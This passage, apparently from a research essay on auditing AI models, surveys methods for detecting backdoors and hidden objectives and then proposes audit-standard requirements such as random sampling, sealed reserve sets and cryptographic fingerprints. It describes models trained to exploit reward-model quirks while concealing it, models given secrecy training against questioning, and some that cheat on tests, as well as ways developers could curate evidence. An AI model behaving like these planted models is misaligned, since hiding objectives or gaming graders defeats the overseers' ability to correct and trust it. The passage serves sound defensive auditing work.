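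If 10 in every 1,000 finetuned models had this backdoor, the reviewer would flag eight or nine of them along with about 22 clean ones, so somebody would have to check each flag. The reviewer found none of 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address, and none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model without changing its original weights. Running the models was at least as effective. When Bulut compared the outputs of the original and finetuned models on six ordinary tasks, without the trigger, the same reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 models and 41 of the 48 adapters. The backdoor had made the wrong address slightly more likely even on ordinary requests.

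The weight summary also depended partly on the chosen examples. One of its two tables covered only words from the answers to those six tasks, so a rule about any other word could not appear there.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reports a detector that classified adapters as clean or poisoned with 100% accuracy for three families of models. The detector uses 20 summary statistics of each adapter and was trained on labelled clean and poisoned adapters. Bulut's reviewer had no such training set, and neither would an auditor looking for a new kind of mechanism. The detector also doesn't describe what a poisoned adapter does.

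The subtraction methods need an earlier version of the same model. Anyone can download one for an open model, but for a leading company's private model, the auditor must get it from the company. If the mechanism arose before the earliest version the auditor can get, it is in both sets of weights, and subtracting one from the other removes it from the result.

### Comparing how two versions behave

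An auditor can also compare two models' activations instead of their weights. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) finetunes a public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on a small set of harmless text. The copy learns the suspect's ordinary computation but not its hidden behaviour, because the text never triggers it. The auditor then runs other prompts through both models and looks for large differences in their activations.

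Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also stand out, so the auditor does not need to find the exact trigger. The method would suit screening a large random sample of prompts. It needs access to the suspect model's activations and a suitable public model, and it cannot reveal the mechanism if no prompt comes near the trigger.

In differential auditing, the auditor receives two similar models and knows that one has an undesired behaviour. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) describes six rounds of this, played as a game between two teams. In a round with image classifiers, one model labelled any picture with a small red triangle as a truck. The most successful method made tiny worst-case changes to images and compared the effects on the two models. It identified the bad model 82% of the time, and every time after a hint pointed the team to pictures of trucks,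 but it could not reconstruct the triangle. Comparing the models' internal features gave 9 correct answers out of 15, and random guessing would do at least that well 30% of the time.

The language models were harder to audit. The auditing team uncovered a secret instruction in one model without hints. It needed hints about context to discover that a second model promoted a detergent brand, and a strong hint to discover that a third lacked knowledge of Harry Potter. It never worked out that a fourth had learned to claim cures for incurable diseases, although a hint led it to notice that the model's stories about cancer patients tended to end happily. These were small exploratory rounds, but the auditors knew that one model in each pair was bad, an advantage that real auditors lack.

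### Features learned from broad data

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that breaks a model's activations into parts that people can label. Researchers train it on activations from a large and varied body of text. It learns to write each activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a feature, $f_i$ is how active it is on this input, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises activity, so nearly all the $f_i$ are zero on any given input. Researchers label features the way they label neurons, from the texts that activate them most.

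The list of features comes from a broad range of text, so it can include concepts that a developer left out of the probe dataset. But an auditor can see a feature in use only if some input activates it, and may miss the important one if the inputs are poorly chosen. The auditor also needs the model's activations, and preferably text like its training data.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) uses features from reference models and examines what they fail to explain in the model under audit. The researchers planted three odd objectives, such as promoting a made-up dessert brand, in each of two models. Features learned from the unexplained remainder were on average 5 to 22 times as active on text showing the planted objective as on control text. Suppressing these features cut the behaviour from 100% to zero. However, the researchers had collected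 the remainder from transcripts in which the objective was already visible. The result therefore shows that the method can isolate a mechanism once it acts, but not that it can find one that has stayed idle.

### Anthropic's blind audit

In 2025 Anthropic had people try several of these methods without knowing what they were looking for. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to please reward models, the automated graders that score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed quirks of these graders, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the quirks without revealing that it was doing so. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned the general objective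 and not just the 47 behaviors.

Four teams investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to trace the odd behaviour to the model's beliefs about graders and list more than 90% of the quirks.

| Team | Access | Outcome | Researcher-hours to the key discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Succeeded | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Succeeded | 31 |
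| 3 | Weights and training data, no sparse autoencoders | Succeeded | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Failed | Over 70 without finding it |

One researcher in Team 1 made the discovery alone by running a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours through the model and checking which features became active. One feature responded to text about quirks of reward models, and the texts that activated it most included the invented documents. Team 2 found the same feature less directly. Team 3 wrote the opening words of the model's supposedly private notes, let it continue, and noticed that it kept mentioning reward models and a study from Oxford. The team was about to search the training data for those terms when another clue led it to the documents.

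All three successful teams found the documents in the training data, which Team 4 did not have. Team 3 succeeded without using the weights it had, so the result doesn't show that access to the weights made the difference. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search by meaning, with Team 1's sentence as the query, would have returned the same documents. The autoencoder did better on some other queries.

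Searching the training data worked well here because the secret was written there in plain words. About 450 of the 4.5 million texts, or 1 in 10,000, described the quirks. A person reading texts at random would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one, so a search that brings them to the top saves a lot of work. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the game may have been unrealistically easy for teams with the data. A model could instead pick up an objective from many small influences that never mention it.

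The developer also supplies the training data, and the auditors in the game did not get all of it. For the last stage of training, they received only the highest-scoring quarter of the episodes, without the ones that had taught the model to resist questioning. This was part of the game's design, but a real developer could likewise choose which training examples an auditor sees.

### AuditBench and automated prompts

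The last approach is to have another AI model write many varied prompts. The auditor needs little from the developer except permission to ask many questions, ideally in unusual formats. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide the largest comparison of this approach with white-box tools. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a hidden loyalty to Russia's interests and made-up citations, in a 70-billion-weight open model. They trained each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and with either lighter or heavier secrecy training, which produced 56 models.

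The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and an audit succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus automated continuations of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus automated writing of the user's messages | 53.2% |
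| Chat, plus automated openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, a general auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus adjusting activations to promote honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box and make the model write something other than a normal reply. Secrecy training had mostly shaped the models' answers as an assistant, so other kinds of text revealed more. One model praised the work of Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. When one tool had it write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated such users, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

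Automation mattered as much as the formats. When the agent had to write the unusual inputs itself, it succeeded no more often than with ordinary chat. It often neglected the tools, and it never used raw-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. In the automated versions, a second model wrote a varied batch of inputs, ran them all and gave the agent the results.

White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and given the lighter secrecy training. On these models, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the heavier secrecy training, they lowered it by nearly 4 points. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and given the heavier secrecy training, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

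The choice of inputs probably explains part of this. Three of the white-box tools, including the sparse autoencoder, read activations from the same 50 general prompts. If those prompts did not trigger the hidden behaviour, its mechanism may have been inactive in everything the tools examined. Models trained on documents about their own behaviour seem to carry more of it into unrelated text. Before any secrecy training, they also confessed more often in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, on about 51% of prompts compared with about 9% for models trained on conversations.

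White-box results are also hard to interpret. Promoting honesty made models claim faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features about the format of competition problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. A stronger agent might do better with the same evidence, as a person did in Anthropic's game. Even for this agent, the tools were sometimes decisive. With a model that was quietly hostile to AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, 8 using the autoencoder, and 14 using a tool that describes activations in words.

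Different tools also help detect different behaviors. With ordinary chat, the agent detected a model's concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs but its habit of deferring to users in only 17. With Petri's transcripts, it detected the concern for animals in 37 runs and the deference in 41, so an auditor should not drop a tool just because its average is low.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model, then trained one adapter that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. When the adapter is added to a new copy, that copy often correctly describes a behaviour that was absent from the adapter's training. On AuditBench, the agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool they tested. The best tool in AuditBench's current results reaches 58%, so the adapter's lead may be small. To use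 this method, the auditor needs permission to finetune the developer's model many times.

Background information can affect an automated auditor too. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave Petri's auditing agents different resources for testing coding agents and found that the behaviour the auditors drew out could depend on those resources. A developer who supplies the background material may therefore influence the prompts without writing any of them.

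### Planted behaviours as a positive control

Planted mechanisms can serve as a positive control for an audit, like the sample known to contain a virus that a laboratory runs alongside its blood tests. If the test misses that sample, the laboratory discards its negative results. For an audit, someone outside the search team adds known mechanisms to copies of the developer's model, then gives the team a mixture of altered and unaltered copies without saying which are which. If the audit misses a planted mechanism, it cannot support a claim that the developer's model lacks a similar one, because it would find nothing whether or not the mechanism was there.

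The share of planted mechanisms that the team finds, $d$, shows how much a clean result is worth. If the chance that the model has a dangerous mechanism was $\pi$ before the audit, and the search gives no false alarms, the chance after finding nothing is

$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d)+(1-\pi)}$$

Starting from a 10% chance, the result depends heavily on $d$:

| Share of planted mechanisms found | Chance that a mechanism is present after a clean result |
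|---|---|
| 22% (average on AuditBench's hardest models) | 8.0% |
| 58% (AuditBench's best tool) | 4.5% |
| 86% | 1.5% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

If the detection rate is the same as for the hardest models, a clean audit is little evidence that a model has no hidden mechanism. The team would also need many controls to show that the rate is high. As with planted conversations, finding all 20 of 20 shows only that the rate is at least 86%, and showing that it is at least 95% would require finding 59 of 59.

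The unaltered copies show how often the team raises false alarms, but an alarm about an unaltered copy may be a real discovery. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their agents could find problems that were already in the original model.

### Are planted behaviours easier to find?

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than real ones. Researchers usually install them with brief, narrow finetuning, which can leave a clear mark on a small part of the model. A mechanism that develops slowly over months of training might leave a fainter, more scattered mark. Sheshadri and colleagues list this among the limitations of AuditBench.

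A test by Shenoy and colleagues supports the objection. When they added a behaviour to the model after training their adapter, the adapter got the model to describe it in 22% to 26% of answers, depending on the behaviour. The rate was only 8% to 10% when the behaviour had been in the original model all along. The gap could be far larger for methods that subtract one version of a model from another. A team that plants a backdoor in a copy and compares it with the original may find the backdoor easily, but the real mechanism might be in both versions. If the real model has no clean version, a fair control would withhold the clean original from the team.

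Planting can also make a behaviour artificially hard to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined published model organisms, which are models with planted behaviours, and found that crude training had damaged many of them. One set kept only about 86% of the original model's score for chat quality. Across 19 models from another set, a simple tool for reading activations recovered the planted behaviour better from models that had kept more of their general ability, with a correlation of 0.76 when ability was measured by a knowledge test. But in some of the models trained on documents, the behaviour was artificially easy to find, because training had left traces in their activations that pointed to it. The way somebody builds the controls can therefore make the same tool look too good or too bad.

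One method has also worked on behaviours that nobody planted for the test. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, finetune a model on open examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small fraction $p$ of the adjustable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should pick it up more easily. They measure

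$$R = \frac{\text{strength of the behaviour after finetuning a fraction } p}{\text{strength after finetuning all the adjustable weights}}$$

An open model from Alibaba sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run, but earlier researchers needed a large automated search to find prompts that show this. With 5% of the adjustable weights, $R$ was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. Safety training discourages outbursts and drug advice, which may be another reason the model was slow to learn them. Comparing different models on the same behaviour gives clearer evidence. Google's Gemma 3, which tends to express distress in long conversations, recovered nearly all of that behaviour with 15% to 25% of the weights, while two models without the tendency did not.

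The auditor must guess the behaviour, but does not need to know the trigger, and must have permission to finetune the model. The fraction of weights changed also matters, because changing too many teaches the behaviour to any model. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

Because positive controls may be unrealistic, they provide stronger evidence of an audit's weaknesses than of its reliability. If a team misses controls that may be unusually easy to find, its clean result is weak evidence that the model has no dangerous mechanism. Even if the team finds them all, the estimate of $d$ may be too high for a real mechanism, so the auditor should treat the chances in the table as optimistic.

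### What theory says about detection

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied the limits of detection through a game between an attacker and a defender involving functions that give yes-or-no answers.

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs, $D$, and an ordinary function, $f$, from an agreed class of functions.
2. Chance picks the trigger, $x^*$, from $D$.
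3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function, $f^*$, from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on the trigger but may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender sees the function's full description and can draw more random inputs. Christiano and colleagues call a class of functions defendable if some defender strategy wins with high probability against every attacker. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who chose it could too easily make the backdoored function look ordinary.

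Whether the defender can win depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The standard measure is the VC dimension, $d_{VC}$: the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function giving every possible pattern of answers. Take the rules that say yes to every number above some cut-off. For a single number, such a rule can give either answer. For two numbers, no rule can say yes to the smaller and no to the larger, so the VC dimension is 1. For a defender with unlimited computing time, the highest achievable probability of winning is

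$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d_{VC}\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can be almost sure of winning only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d_{VC}$. If the VC dimension is 1,000, a backdoor that affects one input in a million is easy to detect in this game, but one that affects one in a thousand may leave the defender guessing.

The rarer backdoor is easier to detect because the defender already has the suspicious input and only needs to know what the ordinary function would output. To find out, the defender learns a new function from random examples, which will rarely include a rare backdoor, and compares the two functions' outputs on that input. Repeating this with fresh examples and taking a majority vote makes the result more reliable. Activation-matched finetuning follows similar reasoning, since it trains a copy on harmless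 text, and the copy then differs from the suspect model near the trigger.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, when the defender's computing time is limited, any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from random examples can also be defended efficiently. The reverse is not always true, so detecting a backdoor can be easier than learning the function. Looking inside the function can help, as with decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. When inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to count the questions on the suspicious input's path through the tree. A rare exception needs a long chain of questions, so an unusually long chain is a warning sign.

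This game is easier than an audit, where the auditor isn't given the trigger. Cryptographic results show that, under standard assumptions, even someone with the complete model cannot efficiently detect some hidden behaviours. No search method can therefore rule out every possible hidden mechanism.

Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a perfectly disguised mechanism by accident, though it could produce one that is hard to read. They also point out that an investigator may be able to examine the whole training process as well as the finished weights, and that this might reveal a trigger hidden in the weights.

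## What an audit standard should require

An audit standard has to turn these findings into rules that an auditor can apply and a reader can check. It has to cover the four forms of curation as well as substitution, in which the developer gives the auditor a different model from the one it deploys. No single rule covers all of these.

### Eight requirements

In this table, "Prevents" means the developer can't do it while the rule is in force. "Detectable" means the auditor or a reader has a reasonable chance of noticing it, and "Open" means the rule doesn't help.

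| Requirement | Selection | Editing | Omission | Mislabelling | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor draws examples at random and labels them | Prevents | Open | Prevents for listed records, open for unlisted ones | Prevents | Open |
| Developer keeps a record of exclusions | Detectable | Open | Detectable if recorded | Open | Open |
| Auditor holds a sealed reserve set | Detectable | Detectable | Detectable | Detectable | Open |
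| Findings meet a minimum certified radius | Open | Prevents reversals within the radius | Prevents reversals within the radius | Prevents reversals within the radius | Open |
| Auditor inspects abstentions | Detectable if some triggers remain | Detectable if some triggers remain | Detectable if some triggers remain | Detectable | Open |
| Auditor must find positive controls | Detectable | Detectable | Detectable | Open | Open |
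| Auditor may report refusals | Detectable | Open | Detectable | Open | Detectable |
| Developer publishes fingerprints before the draw and proves which files it used | Open | Prevents later edits | Prevents later deletions | Prevents later relabelling | Prevents |

Omitting records is the hardest tactic to prevent, because random draws and fingerprints cover only the records on the developer's list. A standard should therefore require at least one source of examples that the developer does not control.

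The developer should log each rule it used to exclude records, with the date and the number of records removed, so that the auditor knows those records existed. The developer should also keep the removed records so that the auditor can sample them. Suppose a developer removed 1.2 million of 10 million records because they contained file attachments. If the auditor draws 299 of those at random and none triggers the mechanism, triggers probably make up less than 1% of the removed records.

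The sealed reserve set consists of examples that the auditor gathers separately and keeps from the developer until the findings are final. The auditor uses them to test whether circuits found on other examples still work. Rai and colleagues' circuit for questions about the first object would have failed this test if the reserve set had contained questions about the eighth object. A developer that has seen the reserve set can train a model on it, so each audit needs a new set.

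If the standard sets a minimum certified radius for the components that a developer's safety argument relies on, it should also bar the developer from keeping more examples confidential than that radius covers. Positive controls do little against mislabelling, since whoever plants a mechanism also knows the right labels for it. The right to report refusals does not give the auditor more examples, but it lets the auditor tell readers which requests the developer refused, including any request to check the deployed model.

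### Fingerprints of weights and data

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, gives 64 characters whether the file holds one sentence or all the weights of a large model. Changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and with a secure method nobody can feasibly build another file with the same one. A developer can publish the fingerprint of its weights without revealing the weights. If a text is short and somebody might guess it, the developer adds a secret random number before hashing it.

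A list of millions of records needs a fingerprint that lets the auditor check one record at a time. The usual solution is a Merkle tree. The developer hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until only one hash is left:

$$h_{12}=H(h_1\,\|\,h_2),\qquad h_{34}=H(h_3\,\|\,h_4),\qquad h_{1234}=H(h_{12}\,\|\,h_{34})$$

Here $H$ is the hashing method and $\|$ means joining two strings. The developer publishes only $h_{1234}$. To show later that record 3 was on the list, it hands over the record along with $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The auditor computes $h_3$, $h_{34}$ and $h_{1234}$, then checks that $h_{1234}$ matches the published value. For a list of 10 million records, the developer hands over 24 hashes with the record, which total less than a kilobyte.

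The order of the steps matters as much as the cryptography:

1. The developer freezes the weights and a numbered list of records, including the ones it has excluded, and publishes the fingerprints of both.
2. The auditor publishes the fingerprints of its reserve set and of a secret random number.
3. A public source that neither side controls, such as a lottery, produces another random number. The auditor combines the two numbers to choose which records to draw.
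4. The developer hands over those records, and the auditor checks each against the published fingerprint.
5. The auditor checks the fingerprint of the weights and runs circuit discovery.
6. The auditor writes down its findings, then opens the reserve set and tests them on it.
7. After release, the auditor checks at random times that the machines serving the public use weights with the same fingerprint.

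An audit standard should require the developer to freeze the weights and fingerprint the records before the lottery draws the examples. Otherwise, the developer could adjust the model to the auditor's examples or edit the chosen records before handing them over. The lottery also protects the developer, because an auditor who picked the numbers alone could steer the draw towards records that look bad.

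### Proving which files produced a result

If the weights stay on the developer's machines, the auditor needs a proof that the results came from the right files.

Secure hardware can show an auditor which program and data were used. Some processors have a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The processor hashes the program and data it loads there, then signs the hashes with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with the published fingerprints. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues report in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried protected evaluations of this kind on Nvidia chips, using software from the nonprofit OpenMined, but only with small systems that were not in public use. Godinot and colleagues note that secure hardware also requires trust in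 its manufacturer.

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for that trust. The developer proves that a result came from running a known program on the fingerprinted weights, and anyone can verify the proof without seeing the weights. Godinot and colleagues cite earlier protocols that audit a model this way without revealing the model or the data. They warn that these protocols need the developer's active cooperation and can add a lot of computation.

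Circuit discovery would multiply that computation. With five blends for each of 10,000 examples, EAP-IG takes at least 50,000 runs of the model. Spot-checking would require less computation. The developer publishes a fingerprint of all 10,000 sets of scores, and the auditor then asks for proofs of 59 chosen at random. If at least 5% of the results are false, the chance of picking no false ones is at most $0.95^{59}$, or about 5%. A developer who falsified only ten results would probably escape this check, so it is better for verifying averages than for detecting rare mechanisms.

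### Unchanged data can still be dishonest

A fingerprint can prove that a file has not changed since the developer published the fingerprint, but it can't reveal earlier changes. If a developer deletes 1,000 awkward records on Monday and publishes the fingerprint of the remaining records on Tuesday, every later check will succeed because the fingerprint was computed without the deleted records.

Promptly publishing a fingerprint of each day's records makes hiding records harder, because the developer has to decide what to leave out before anyone knows what a future audit will examine. Planted conversations can then test whether the daily records are complete.

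The fingerprint of the weights has a similar limit, since it shows that the auditor examined the deployed file but not that the file is safe. It also changes after harmless edits, such as rounding the weights to make the model run faster, so a standard has to say what happens then. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings expire automatically when those conditions are no longer met. The simplest such rule is to treat any model with a new fingerprint as a new model until the auditor has rerun an agreed set of tests on it.

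### Existing rules on supplied evidence

Financial auditors have long had to work with evidence supplied by the company they are auditing. When they use a company's own information, International Standard on Auditing 500 requires them to obtain evidence, where necessary, that the information is accurate and complete. The American standard, AS 1105, is similar.

Accuracy and completeness need different tests. To check accuracy, an auditor can pick entries from a company's accounts and look for the invoices behind them. This cannot reveal a missing entry, so to check completeness the auditor starts outside the accounts, for example with delivery notes, and looks for the matching entries. An auditor of an AI developer can do the same by planting conversations and then searching for them in the developer's logs.

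Financial standards also cover refusals. Under the international standard ISA 705 and the American AS 3105, an auditor who can't get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, and gives an adverse opinion only on evidence that the accounts are seriously wrong. Brundage and colleagues cite both standards but go further, saying that auditors should "make adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification. The standards' approach suits an interpretability audit better, because a refusal leaves the claim that a dangerous mechanism is absent without support but doesn't show that the model has one.

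The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. They must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. If the auditor could not examine something, the audit report must explain why, so EU law already contains a version of the right to report refusals. The companies may remove confidential information from the published version. The Act concerns platforms' legal duties and has no rules for tracing mechanisms inside a model. Legal rights to data also don't guarantee prompt access. Godinot and colleagues cite cases in which companies repeatedly delayed, or did not provide, data that they had promised or were legally required to share.

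Developers can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), a company that signs the code must decide who is responsible for assessing how it handles systemic risks, and report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The code puts no direct obligations on outside assurance providers and lets companies decide how to organise the work. It separately calls for outside evaluations of the riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when a company can't find a qualified evaluator.

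New York City's rules for automated hiring tools, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, are narrower but more specific about data. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, normally using employers' historical records. The auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the published summary must give the reason, the number of people in the group and their selection rate.

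That is a working example of a record of exclusions, but the 2% threshold would be a bad rule for interpretability audits, because a dangerous mechanism may act on far fewer than 2% of inputs.

According to Goyal and colleagues, the reporting duty in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, applies only to a narrow class of "critical safety incidents", and the Hugging Face attack did not trigger it. The law would not stop a developer from choosing the examples for an interpretability audit.

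### How much assurance an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. Their cost figures are very rough.

| Level | Length and cost | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents | Any intentional concealment |
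| 2 | Months, $1 million or more | Cherry-picked evaluation results | Long-running concealment, problems in areas the auditor did not sample |
| 3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | Most concealment and serious misrepresentation | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including selective disclosure | Entirely new evasion techniques |

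They recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought the third might become feasible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

At the second level, auditors can catch cherry-picking, but they assume that the areas they sample are representative and that the developer isn't actively deceiving them. A developer who deliberately curates the examples violates both assumptions, so auditors at this level should not claim that the developer could not have hidden anything.

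Still, the upper levels are expensive mainly because they cover a whole company, including secret training runs and tampered hardware. Protecting one probe dataset is a smaller job. An auditor working at the second level could already draw records at random, keep a sealed reserve set and run positive controls. The safeguards against omission that Brundage and colleagues list include random sampling of logs, protected channels for whistleblowers and comparisons between public and private documents.

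### Current access terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

For now, outside evaluators work under private agreements, and the terms have improved quickly. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text before METR published it in June.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the material and publish reasoned conclusions. It says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Six METR employees work in its offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic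 can still require some redactions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. METR may also disclose whether redactions affected its findings, as it did in its November review.

The principles OpenAI set out in September include time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay is reasonable for a flaw that others could exploit. But the eventual report should describe the model as the auditor found it and include that model's fingerprint, so that the finding stays on record after the repair.

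Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The agreements OpenAI announced in November appear much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

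Transluce has published the terms of its work at OpenAI in unusual detail. Its staff will have six weeks there from early December, with access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI pays for the computing but does not pay Transluce, and staff need OpenAI's approval to take part. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models.

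Transluce will also record its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. According to Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find.

Against the eight requirements, Transluce's terms are strong on reporting refusals but weaker on the choice of examples. The published terms don't give Transluce the right to draw transcripts at random from a complete list. They also ban it from publishing about internal models, so the board committee will know about the models that have access to OpenAI's own systems, but the public won't.

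### Cost, trade secrets, privacy and security

Developers have serious reasons to resist wider access. A full audit may cost a million dollars or more. Outsiders could leak secrets, and even ordinary access through a programming interface can help someone copy a model or extract its training data, as Goyal and colleagues point out. Wider access could also expose users' private conversations. Someone who stole the weights could misuse a dangerous model, and export controls may restrict which foreign nationals can see certain material.

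Gomez and colleagues write that access to technical information improves an audit but raises the risk of a leak, and that employing the auditors in-house lowers that risk but makes their independence less convincing. They suggest giving different auditors different levels of access, limiting how long access lasts, and using clean rooms, which are isolated places for examining confidential material.

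Brundage and colleagues add that the auditor's working environment should stop the developer from watching the tests. Otherwise the developer could learn what is in the reserve set from the computers that run it. If the sampled records are private conversations, secure hardware could run them all through the model and show the auditor only the few that cause unusual internal activity, with names removed.

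The main question about trade secrets is whether an auditor could manage with less than full access. Goyal and colleagues tested this by training small networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit. They varied how much of the model the probe could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was.

| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the gap between two groups' average results | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe |
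| Detecting answers that came from a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to internals |
| Detecting lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights | Access to one internal layer, then more examples |

Extra queries reduced the average error on the gap between groups by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, while extra access to internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs. A company that wants to protect its internals could reasonably offer a fairness auditor more data instead.

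For the other two tasks, the researchers measured how often a probe gave a higher suspicion score to a false answer than to an honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the classifier's final yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.5 when detecting swapped answers, however many queries it had. Access to the classifier's raw score added 0.08 on average, access to the last internal layer added 0.06, and access to the first internal layer added 0.05.

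In lie detection, more training examples could make up for some missing access to a model's internal layers, but not all of it. Probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no internal layers, 0.92 with 100 examples and one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 examples and one internal layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, so a developer could keep most layers private with little effect on this kind of audit. But on types of lie that were absent from their training, probes with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and extra training examples often made the drop worse.

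These results only partly answer the trade-secret objection. Two of the three tasks used small classifiers, trained on synthetic data with five input features, that are very different from a leading language model. The lie detection task used real language models, but the auditor had labelled examples of the behaviour. None of the tasks involved circuit discovery, which needs activations and gradients from the whole network. Extra queries therefore can't replace internal access in an interpretability audit, though a developer can offer supervised access on its own premises instead of handing over a copy of the weights.

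How much access an auditor needs also differs between models. Lie detectors given only the text of the replies scored 0.78 on one model and 0.91 on another. Goyal and colleagues warn that an access rule based on one model may not suit the next. A standard could avoid this problem by requiring a result instead of a fixed list of access rights. The developer could then restrict access to protect its secrets, as long as the auditor still found the positive controls. Because the lie detectors did badly on unfamiliar lies, those controls should differ from the examples the audit team used to develop its tools.

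### A sample clause

In the following clause, the sample sizes and the number of planted mechanisms come from the earlier calculations at 95% confidence, and the other numbers are illustrative. By the same arithmetic, if 300 random checks all show the right fingerprint, the deployed weights were probably the audited ones at least 99% of the time.

For the certified circuit, the clause assumes that each run deletes 99% of the examples and that a component needs 85% of the votes to be included. A component then needs about 94.6% of the votes to be guaranteed to stay in the circuit after ten edits, so the clause lets the developer withhold ten examples.

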